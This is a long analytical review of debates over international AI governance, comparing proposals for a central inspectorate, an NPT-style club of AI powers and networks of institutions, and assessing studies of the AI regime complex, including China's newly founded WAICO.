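A central body can improve coordination by preventing conflicting mandates and giving governments one place to settle related questions. That matters for AI because a rule about computing power or data would affect almost every use of the technology. But separate institutions sometimes coordinate without a central body. Several international organisations have worked to cut greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, and a collection of trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO.

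Both examples only partly support the argument that institutions can organise themselves freely. The organisations that cut emissions often did so at the request of the UN climate convention's members, so a central forum was already prompting them. The trade agreements took decades to merge, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inaction and forum shopping prevailed for many years before the merger. They also doubt that AI institutions would compete on equal terms, since a few countries and companies control most of the computing power and expertise.

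Trade provides evidence for four of the six considerations, sometimes both for and against centralisation. The WTO illustrates power and coherence, its creation illustrates slowness, and its treatment of patents illustrates forum shopping. This relies heavily on one subject, which differs from AI in an important way. Governments can check fairly easily whether another country has raised a tariff and can respond by raising their own, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected violations of AI rules to be hard to detect. Arms control is probably a better comparison for military AI. The states with a technological lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyber warfare.

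### A fate worse than fragmentation

Cihon and colleagues conclude that "locking-in an inadequate structure may pose a fate worse than fragmentation". They reason that a failed central body can survive and block a better one, because governments that paid to set it up may be unwilling to start again. A public failure could also make governments doubt that any international body can govern AI. Building the new body would also have taken attention and money from institutions that already had experience. A fragmented arrangement leaves open the option of centralising later, as happened in trade.

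This is a good argument for caution, supported by Alter and Raustiala's observation that institutions are harder to close than to create. But fragmentation can become permanent too. Cihon and colleagues point out that early choices constrain later ones. The Montreal Protocol took its approach of targets and timetables from an earlier treaty on air pollution, and that approach then shaped the Kyoto Protocol and most countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. Similarly, Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted to begin early because they thought national AI policies would be hard to undo once adopted. Waiting is safer only if separate AI institutions are easier to merge later than a bad central one is to reform, and Cihon and colleagues offer little evidence on that beyond the history of trade.

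The other half of the conclusion, that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, is such a weak claim that it is hard to dispute. The paper describes a well-designed body as powerful and adaptable, with a manageable mandate and parts that governments could add over time. But it also warns, in its discussion of brittleness, that the qualities that make an institution powerful can make it slow to adapt, and it does not explain how to get both power and adaptability.

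They also doubt that the structure of governance is always the problem. If the leading states do not want rules on military AI, a new organisation could become just another place for them to disagree.

The journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, came out in December 2020 and kept both the balance of considerations and the two recommendations. Its main addition was to apply the trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, which the conference paper had defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The earlier paper had mentioned this possibility only in passing, warning that such machines could create risks outside an older institution's mandate and that forum shopping could delay urgently needed rules. The first point favours flexible institutions and the second favours a central one. The prospect of such machines also makes waiting riskier,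 because governments might not have the decades that trade negotiators had.

### Conflict, coordination and catalyst

Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and it has. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7, the UN and the ITU held meetings on AI, while China prepared its own conference and continued to build a new AI organisation, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

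To find out whether such an arrangement is good enough, Cihon and colleagues proposed to monitor it under three headings:

- **Conflict:** how far the institutions' principles, rules and goals contradict or undermine one another
- **Coordination:** whether they take steps to complement one another, for instance through joint projects
- **Catalyst:** whether they organise themselves to fill gaps, such as AI-enabled cyber warfare, which international law did not clearly cover

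They suggest the same three methods for all of these. The first is to survey experts and the people who work in or with the institutions. The second is network analysis, which could map how institutions cite one another's documents. Two groups that rarely cite each other are probably working separately, while a body that all the others cite may be turning into a centre. The third is to have software compare official statements and meeting minutes, and judge whether a sentence in one follows from or contradicts a sentence in another.

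The methods suit some of the three headings better than others. Comparing texts could reveal open conflict, but Raustiala and Victor found that governments often cover up disagreements with broad wording, so two vague declarations may look compatible until someone tries to apply them. Gaps are even harder to detect, because software that compares existing rules will not find a subject that has none. Surveys are probably the best of the three methods for finding gaps.

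The scheme would work best for tracking change. *Governance Fragmentation* argues that researchers can compare how fragmented a subject is with its own past or with another subject, but that regime complexes have no quality that would allow such comparisons. Repeated surveys of the same institutions would provide evidence of changes in fragmentation.

Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or a coordinating board of UN agency heads could review the results regularly, to inform a democratic decision on whether to centralise further. Either body would be judging an arrangement that its own organisation is part of. Cihon and colleagues also do not say how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, would justify a central body, so governments could agree on every finding and still disagree about whether to create one.

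## What do supporters of central bodies and of networks argue now?

Supporters of a central body for AI now argue mainly that AI could cause a catastrophe. If a single AI system could do harm across the world, rules that leave out even one capable country may not protect the rest. Supporters of networks answer that the United States and China will not submit to a body with that much authority, and that several linked institutions can start work without such a body. Few proposals since 2023 would put all AI governance under one institution. The dispute is over whether one institution among many needs the power to inspect AI developers and stop them.

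The debate changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Two years earlier, Cihon, Maas and Kemp had worried mostly about slow negotiations, the cost of attending meetings and forum shopping, and had treated very capable machines as a later prospect. After ChatGPT, general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of tasks, were improving quickly, and some of the people building them were asking for international control.

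### The case for an inspector

In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought that within ten years AI systems could conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking the use of computing power and energy would help it find such projects. Before any agency existed, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme, and individual countries could then implement them.

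OpenAI's founders also suggested that governments could set up a project for the leading developers to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improve each year. Smaller models would need no licence or audit. The founders likened the risks of 2023's systems to those of other internet technologies, so their plan would have put little burden on anything OpenAI then sold. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed the idea within weeks, according to Klein and Patrick.

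In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues gave a fuller argument in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The eleven authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, point out that people can use AI products from other countries, and that a misused or faulty system can do damage far from where a company built it. A government that regulates its own developers well is therefore still exposed to systems built elsewhere. It may also hesitate to regulate strictly if its rivals do not. The authors conclude that governance may need to cover all countries, especially those with the leading companies.

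The number of countries that matter could also grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs 100 million dollars to train would cost 100,000 dollars six years later, and a country with no AI industry could host a dangerous project. This is the best reason to think that no state can stay outside the rules. It applies even without superintelligence, because a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid would be dangerous enough.

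Ho and colleagues describe four institutions that could share the work.

| Proposed body | Main job | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The technology changes faster than standards; states may not join |
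| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Dangerous technology may spread along with useful technology |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct joint research on making AI safe | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies may not share their models; researchers would leave the leading companies |

Of the four bodies, only the governance organisation resembles an inspector, and the paper leaves open whether any of them should be new. Unless one had authority over the others, they would look much like a small regime complex.

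Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder to reach. The least intrusive option is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. An international body could instead check whether each state has adopted good rules, as ICAO does for aviation. The most intrusive option is for inspectors to visit large data centres.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, chose the middle option. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. Other countries could then ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names the aviation and shipping organisations as models. Ho and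 colleagues observe that states already refuse flights from countries without ICAO certification, which gives governments a strong reason to stay certified.

The import ban gives countries a reason to join an organisation that cannot force them to. It would work best against small countries, because if the United States or China stayed out, other governments would have to give up a large share of their own trade to enforce it. The ban would also be harder to enforce than a similar rule in aviation, since customs officers can tell where a plane took off but not which AI system helped design a part. The plan covers only civilian AI.

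*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with national regulation and building an international inspectorate on top of it. Governments might first require audits of data centres and advance approval for the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model. An International AI Agency would then help make these national systems consistent. Like the IAEA, it would set safeguard standards, carry out inspections, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. Governments could eventually let its auditors into their data centres. This order is more realistic than starting with a treaty, but it leaves the hardest step, foreign inspection, until last.

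### A club of AI powers

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) discuss military AI. Robert Trager also co-wrote both of the 2023 papers, but here he and his co-authors doubt that international rules for civilian AI could stop an arms race. They consider four arrangements that might govern the AI that states themselves develop.

| Arrangement | Who may develop the most advanced AI | Main weakness |
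|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use ("NPT+") | A few major powers | They may go on racing one another |
| Verifiable limits | Any country, up to a set limit | Major powers may refuse inspection |
| International monopoly | One international body | A state could take control of it |
| Hegemony | Whoever gains a decisive lead | Nothing ensures that the winner shows restraint |

They find NPT+ the most feasible. It takes its name from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under it, the powers that have the technology keep it from spreading, for instance by controlling chip exports, and agree among themselves on norms for using it. In return, other countries get some of the benefits, perhaps by using advanced models online without being able to copy them. Leading states have reason to support this bargain because it protects their position. They also have less to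 fear from cheating, since the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons upsets the balance of power far less than the first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues are pessimistic about verifiable limits because they find no clear historical case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Major powers did sign the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, the treaty had no system of verification, and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States left a treaty against missile defences once they began to look workable.

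On the paper's account, great powers have not admitted inspectors to limit a weapon they could not replace. They have admitted them for other weapons, so the finding is narrower than it first appears. The paper's own list of treaties includes the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an intrusive verification system.

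An international monopoly would need less inspection because one body would control something essential, such as the supply of advanced chips. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American government study, proposed this for nuclear technology in 1946, arguing that inspection alone could not provide security. The plan failed, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim to know whether a new version could succeed.

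NPT+ also has a weakness: it depends on the danger levelling off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, another warhead added little, so they could agree to limit the number. If each improvement in AI brings a new advantage instead, members of the club will keep racing and cutting corners on safety. Fewer countries would then be taking the risk under NPT+, but the risk would remain. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this and think it is too early to say which arrangement would work best.

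### The case for many institutions

Klein and Patrick argue that the world needs a shared scientific understanding of AI, common standards, a way to spread the benefits, and protection against threats to collective security. They give three reasons for dividing this work among several institutions. Institutions can make progress on all four needs at once. Membership can vary, so a scientific panel can include everyone while a smaller group acts quickly on urgent problems. Governments can begin with declarations and codes of conduct without waiting for a treaty.

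Their objections to an AI version of the IAEA are practical. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large programmes that even governments have trouble hiding. AI is much easier to spread, apart from the most advanced chips, and private companies with little reason to slow down do most of the development. During the Cold War, countries that wanted civilian nuclear energy had no alternative supplier, so they had to accept strict conditions. A country that dislikes Western conditions on AI could turn to China. This alternative also weakens NPT+, whose bargain works only if the leading powers offer access on similar terms.

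Klein and Patrick also see problems with a club of chip exporters. As of 2024, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan designed and produced more than 90 per cent of specialised AI chips. Such concentration would normally make controls easier, but China is also the country that Western governments most want to restrict, and depriving it of chips gives it little reason to cooperate on anything else.

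They admit that a regime complex has familiar problems, namely overlaps, gaps, weak accountability, and openings for dissatisfied states to forum shop or found rival bodies. They propose early agreement on shared principles and wide participation, as when Britain invited China to its 2023 AI safety summit. These are mild remedies for collective security, which they expect to be the hardest of the four jobs.

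Roberts and colleagues argue that two kinds of problem make a strong central body difficult to create. First-order cooperation problems come from the absence of a world government, which means no state can be sure that others will keep an agreement. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Second-order problems come from international institutions, which now involve more states than when they were founded, deal with more complex issues, have rules that are slow to change, and have overlapping mandates.

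Roberts and colleagues compare an IAEA for AI, a few new specialised bodies, and a stronger version of the existing regime complex. An IAEA for AI would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies, and those companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to influence it. The original IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after governments agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A few specialised bodies would be easier to establish, but they could divide authority further.

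They therefore prefer to strengthen existing institutions through common goals, shared information and ways to resolve conflicts between them. An expert body would supply the goals. For economic and social questions, the OECD could fill this role for now, although some states might ignore it as a mostly European organisation. A mandate from the G20 would help, and the G20 has already given the OECD work on international tax.

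Roberts and colleagues concede that actors in a regime complex can shirk their duties or break promises, as governments and companies have done with climate pledges. A bigger difficulty is that adding institutions does not remove first-order problems. If the United States and China distrust each other too much to accept an inspectorate, they may also be unable to agree on common targets. Roberts and colleagues also observe that agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, since so few places can develop advanced AI. That supports a bargain between three powers at least as much as a wide network.

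Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic about having many institutions. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for Brookings, an American research institute, they call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and recommend a "network of networks". They argue that when several institutions work on a problem, one can fail without stopping the others, and governments can see which approach works. Their model is the internet, where data can take another route when a link fails. They also cite ICANN as evidence that self-organised governance can last. Cameron Kerry took part in ICANN's separation from the US government, first as an official and later at a law firm that advised on the plan.

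The best example for supporters of networks is the G7. Its members began work on generative AI in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and by late 2023 they had a code of conduct for developers. The OECD then designed a system for companies to report on how they apply the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group that supports it. This is good evidence that a network can spread a text quickly, but weaker evidence that it can restrain developers, because the code is voluntary.

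The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* sounds more radical, but it is about how hospitals, laboratories, lenders and city governments adopt AI. It treats 2025 as the year incompatible national rules replaced the goal of global governance, and predicts that companies able to work with those rules will shape AI's future. It explicitly sets aside chips and data centres, which an inspectorate would watch, so someone could accept fragmented rules for medical AI and still want one authority over the largest training runs.

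### The UN between the two

Guterres backed an AI watchdog in 2023, but the advisory body he convened that year recommended weaker institutions. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for an independent scientific body and a forum for policy dialogue (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Both would inform governments without having an inspectorate's powers. According to Kerry and colleagues, governments did not take up two of the report's more centralising ideas, a UN body to coordinate standards and a fund for poorer countries under the UN Secretariat.

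Camelli and de Mooij, at New York University, argue that the UN should lead because only it can bring every government together with companies and campaigners. They cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. They argue that rules written by small clubs will reflect the interests of those few countries and firms. They also say that existing international initiatives exclude 118 countries, but that count must leave out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of its members adopted.

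They propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes:

- a common way to test the most advanced models
- a declaration on protecting public information and elections
- a plan for sharing computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism for making national rules compatible
- options for coordinating the institutions that exist

The plan would centralise agenda-setting without centralising authority. Its options for coordination are a council, an observatory and a mechanism linking UN agencies, none of which would carry out inspections.

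Camelli and de Mooij want the work of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to lead to annexes that governments can negotiate and carry out. The Dialogue is the weak point of their proposal because governments designed it for discussion, not negotiation. It meets for two days a year and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. It would need a stronger mandate to do what they propose.

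They also argue that climate governance advanced only when governments combined scattered efforts in a single agreement with annexes. Roberts and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that progress came after governments stopped relying on central bargaining. Both can cite the Paris Agreement, which combines a single framework with national pledges. As a precedent, it fits the UN's middle position but gives little support to an inspectorate.

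### Would the great powers consent?

Both camps accept that little progress is possible on the most dangerous systems without the United States and China. Kerry and colleagues think no wider consensus on military AI is possible until those two agree. Emery-Xu and colleagues think global cooperation on verifiable limits would probably fail if even one great power refused inspection. A network therefore still needs the consent of these states, but it lets other work, such as common standards for medical software, continue in the meantime.

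Governments might consent to inspection if it were less intrusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a register of advanced chips, cryptographic methods for checking compliance without exposing other state activities, and training runs that would start only if several governments supplied a key. These tools would ease worries about secrecy. They would do less to persuade a government that believes it is ahead, because it would still be giving up its lead. Klein and Patrick would start with the smaller steps that reduced mistrust during the Cold War, such as hotlines and exchanges of information about weapons.

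Supporters of networks should change their minds if the United States and China let foreign inspectors into even a few large data centres, because their case relies heavily on the assumption that such access is unattainable. Supporters of a central body should lose confidence if verification becomes cheap and discreet and both governments still refuse it.

### Starting quickly and acting quickly

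Supporters of networks and supporters of central authority both claim the advantage of speed. Supporters of networks mean how soon an institution can begin work, while supporters of central authority care more about how soon someone can act when a dangerous system appears.

Small groups usually begin sooner, though not always by much. The G7 had its code of conduct within a year. But the OECD's AI principles, another success that Kerry and colleagues credit to the network, took three years from the G7's first discussions in 2016. The UN created its advisory body in 2023 and set the first Global Dialogue for July 2026, almost three years later.

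The questions that Emery-Xu and colleagues would ask of any verification regime imply a strict test of speed. The time needed to detect a violation, plus the time other states need to stop it, must be shorter than the time the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. If a forbidden training run takes three months, inspectors need two months to notice it, and governments need another two to respond, the regime fails, however strong its legal powers. A voluntary network with no agreed response would fail even more clearly.

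Exercises and real incidents could show how long detection and response take. If national regulators and informal contacts can stop a dangerous project in days, an international inspectorate would add little. Long delays caused by a lack of authority to act would strengthen the case for one. Ho and colleagues already concede part of the case for small groups, since they would let the leading AI states deal with urgent risks first, but they warn that other countries may be harder to enlist later.

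### Does one gap defeat the whole?

States often cooperate because a country that cheats can expect retaliation later. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving advanced AI might make the violator too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. Kerry and colleagues worry instead about relying on a single institution, because its failure would bring everything to a halt. Which danger matters more depends on the task.

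Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose twenty countries could each host a dangerous project, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its developers under control for a decade. If their failures are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. Suppose also that three institutions watch for the same danger, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is about 94 per cent.

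Having many institutions therefore helps with research, testing and early warning, where one success is enough. It helps much less when every country has to succeed. An inspectorate that raised each country's chance to 99 per cent would raise the chance that all of them succeed from 36 to about 82 per cent. Restricting the technology to three countries, each still at 95 per cent, would raise it to about 86 per cent. This is the reasoning behind NPT+. In practice the failures would not be independent. Countries in a race might all cut corners, and a company that captured the inspectorate could weaken controls everywhere.

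Klein and Patrick accept that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies some insurance. They suggest an early-warning system like the one astronomers in several countries use to track asteroids. However, a developer may be able to hide a training run, a problem that astronomers tracking asteroids don't face.

Much then depends on whether other countries could defend themselves against a system built outside the rules. Ho and colleagues suggest experts with early access to the most advanced models could study coming threats and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If such defences keep up with attacks, a country outside the rules is manageable and a patchwork may be good enough. But one such country could endanger everyone if attackers keep the advantage, for instance in biology.

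Supporters of networks should reconsider if a model from a lightly regulated country caused serious harm abroad that better defences could not have prevented. Supporters of central authority should reconsider if dangerous capabilities spread widely, as falling costs imply they will, and defenders coped. If people could train the most dangerous models on ordinary equipment, the need for universal rules would be greatest, but inspectors could no longer find that training by watching large data centres.

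## What do studies of existing AI institutions find?

Researchers have counted more than a hundred international institutions that deal with AI, and none has authority over the rest. The institutions cluster in Europe and often do similar work. The studies record fairly well who can join each institution and what its documents emphasise, but they offer much less evidence on whether the institutions cooperate or change how companies and governments behave.

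### Counting institutions

The broadest survey is *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. Guey and colleagues, who build on it in their study of China's new AI organisation, call it the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. They report that it coded more than a hundred institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy among them and only a weak division of labour.

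*The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a conference paper by Geith that was apparently an earlier version, outlines the design, which tracks AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 on four dimensions. Roughly, scale is the number of institutions, diversity is how much they differ in kind, density is how far their members and subjects overlap, and hierarchy is whether any of them outranks the others. In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues had already proposed studying the first three. Hierarchy matters because Raustiala and Victor's definition of a regime complex excludes it.

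The weak division of labour is a more important finding than the number of institutions. Ten bodies that all write safety standards for the same companies might clash more than a hundred with separate members and subjects. The overlap could mean that the institutions back one another up, as supporters of networks hope, or that they duplicate work and wear out the officials who attend their meetings. A survey of what institutions are set up to do cannot show which is happening.

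An earlier study, Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance* (2022), sorted initiatives into a two-by-two grid by who led them and whether they worked within existing frameworks or new ones made for AI. The leaders were either states or others, such as companies or the staff of international organisations. Schmitt found that organisations tended to handle AI within existing frameworks, and that a fragmented regime was forming around the OECD.

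That can be consistent with Geith's later abstract for *The Institutional Design of International Organizations in the Global Governance of AI*, which states that no international organisation has become the clear leader, because an organisation can be influential without being in charge. For example, in 2019 the G20 leaders endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, although the OECD could not compel them to.

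It is hard to judge whether a hundred institutions is a lot without a comparison. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, compares AI with other transnational issues. The older studies are a poor baseline because each chose what to include by judgement. Raustiala and Victor named five regimes for plant genes, and Nye put 21 labels on his map of cyberspace. These figures therefore don't show that AI governance is five times as complex as cyberspace.

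Other datasets count policy initiatives or documents rather than institutions. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, lists 734 policy initiatives from 78 countries and regional bodies as of 2024. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) classify more than 950 governance documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. These totals exceed Geith's because one institution can issue many documents and national governments issue their own. The Igarapé Institute does find a surge in its data over the past decade, with the sharpest increase in the latest three years.

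### Many frameworks, few participants

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a paradox in which governance frameworks multiply but only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant ones. Natorski used public documents and attended UN debates and summits on civilian and military AI until mid-2025. The Igarapé Institute's data show a similar imbalance, with most of the documented initiatives coming from high-income countries, particularly the United States and those in Europe, although Latin America and South Asia have become more active.

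This affects how to interpret density. If the same twenty governments sit on ten bodies, those bodies should be able to coordinate fairly easily, but governments outside all ten may benefit little from that coordination.

Natorski also doubts that the presence of companies and campaigners has changed who decides. States have added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and created new forums for it, and many of these admit other participants. He argues that states still control the agenda, the negotiations and the follow-up in both. Most of their agreements are soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce.

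### Rights and safety, or sovereignty and development?

Guey and colleagues compare the purposes of fifteen prominent AI institutions, chosen to represent Western and like-minded groups, universal bodies, regional strategies from developing countries, and initiatives led by China. The fifteen include a law, a treaty, several declarations and a few standing organisations. The study dates from June 2026, about a year after China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and a month before it was founded.

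For each case, they read a public document and scored its emphasis on seven families of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the families go into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a club to 1 for a body open to every state. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

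| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
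| ASEAN guide on AI governance | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
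| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The eight cases from the Seoul declaration down are the Western and like-minded group, and they are the only ones that score below zero. They average about −1.2 and the other seven average about +1.1, so changing a few disputed scores would not eliminate the difference.

The paper's main claim is more fragile. Guey and colleagues argue that WAICO was designed to fill an empty position, as a body open to every state and focused on sovereignty and development. On their map, only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration, hold that position. But UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and scores +1.0, half a point below the Chinese initiative. If a second reader gave UNESCO's recommendation half a point less for rights, the two would be level, and China would no longer have the position to itself.

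The index also favours sovereignty and development because it adds three families and subtracts two, so scores can range from −2 to +3. A document that fully emphasised all five would score +1.0, which looks like a preference for sovereignty and development. Averaging each side before subtracting would give it a zero. Openness may also count twice, since a body that admits every state is likely to praise openness in its founding text, which would shift its position on both axes.

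Guey and colleagues scored the documents by hand and did not measure how often people scoring the same texts separately would agree, allowing for chance. They acknowledge this omission and have published their data so that others can check the scores. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which makes a second set of coders from elsewhere more desirable but is no reason to reject scores that anyone can inspect.

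Comparing a proposal with working bodies is also difficult because a proposal can promise benefits for everyone before anyone has to decide who pays, whereas a treaty reflects the concessions its negotiators had to make. Guey and colleagues tried to correct for this by scoring each body's statement of purpose and measuring formalisation separately. This helps with differences in legal detail, but it cannot show what WAICO's aims would look like after hard bargaining.

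Guey and colleagues make a stronger case for WAICO's distinctiveness in their text than in the map. They argue that UNESCO and the UN combine development with a commitment to human rights, and that no existing general-purpose AI organisation puts development first and admits states without a test of values. They left out the ITU, which is open to all and works on the digital divide, because they consider it a technical agency. They expect it would score near the centre, but have not coded it.

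### WAICO after its founding

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation based in the city, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced before then that it would join.

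WAICO's founding allows a first check of predictions that Guey and colleagues made the month before. They expected members to be mainly developing countries that are absent from Western-led bodies. This fits the founders fairly well. According to Stan, 12 of them are in Asia and 10 in Africa, and the others include three Latin American countries (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela) as well as Serbia, Belarus and Russia. Guey and colleagues also expected no political condition for joining. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions none in its summary of the agreement, although the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights.

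Their last prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the Canadian-French panel. At least two of the 29 do, since Brazil and Serbia had joined the partnership years earlier, but the overlap is still small.

These results are consistent with a second centre of AI governance built around development, but equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that China's diplomatic partners joined a Chinese organisation. Researchers could distinguish between the two by checking whether developing countries close to the United States join later, and whether members get anything they could not get elsewhere.

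The known benefits are modest so far. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If all the places went to the other 28 founders, each would get about 36 a year.

WAICO has also become more formal since Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five. Its signed agreement and list of founders should earn it the points for a charter and a defined membership. The other three points would require a secretariat, a budget and voting rules, which will matter more to what WAICO can do.

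Observers disagree on how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review describes it as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Yet UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guey and colleagues consider whether WAICO could be a competitor to Western clubs, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries work out a common position, and they favour the last of these roles.

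The UN already has such a caucus, a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke, who wrote *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, is a former AI negotiator for the bloc. A group of 29 would represent far fewer governments, so its advantage would have to come from money, training or technology, or from being easier to organise.

Oweke explains that the UN's new AI bodies grew out of the 2024 Global Digital Compact and parallel negotiations. Under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research in an annual report. The panel presents the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. The report is meant to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do.

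Guey and colleagues give the panel and the Dialogue a joint orientation of zero and the highest score for breadth. In principle, these UN bodies could share the work with WAICO by assessing evidence while WAICO provides training. They could also compete with WAICO for the attention of small governments that have only a few AI specialists to send abroad.

### Conflict, coordination and gaps

In 2020, Cihon, Maas and Kemp proposed monitoring AI institutions for conflict, coordination and gaps. The newer studies provide some of the evidence such monitoring would collect, though none was designed for that purpose.

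The studies show differences in emphasis more clearly than conflicts between rules. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which scores −1.0 for emphasis, a few weeks after launching its own initiative, which scores +1.5, so a government can evidently support both. These scores cannot identify actual conflicts, in which following one institution's rule means breaking another's, as almost happened with patents and plant genes.

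Institutions that describe AI in similar terms may still be in conflict. Natorski finds that documents from the UN, the OECD, the G7, NATO and others share an outlook that presents AI as the start of a new era, treats its spread as inevitable, and balances opportunities against risks. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of 84 sets of ethics guidelines. The guidelines appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant and how to apply them.

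The best recent material on coordination comes from Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, published by Brookings. They report on an April 2026 discussion of a draft called *Decoding AI Governance*, issued by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and campaign groups. The draft proposes three tools:

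- **The stack** sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are. It grew from 8 layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.
- **The map** plots instruments against subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability.
- **Anchors and hooks** trace links. An anchor is an instrument that others build on, and a hook is one that builds on an anchor.

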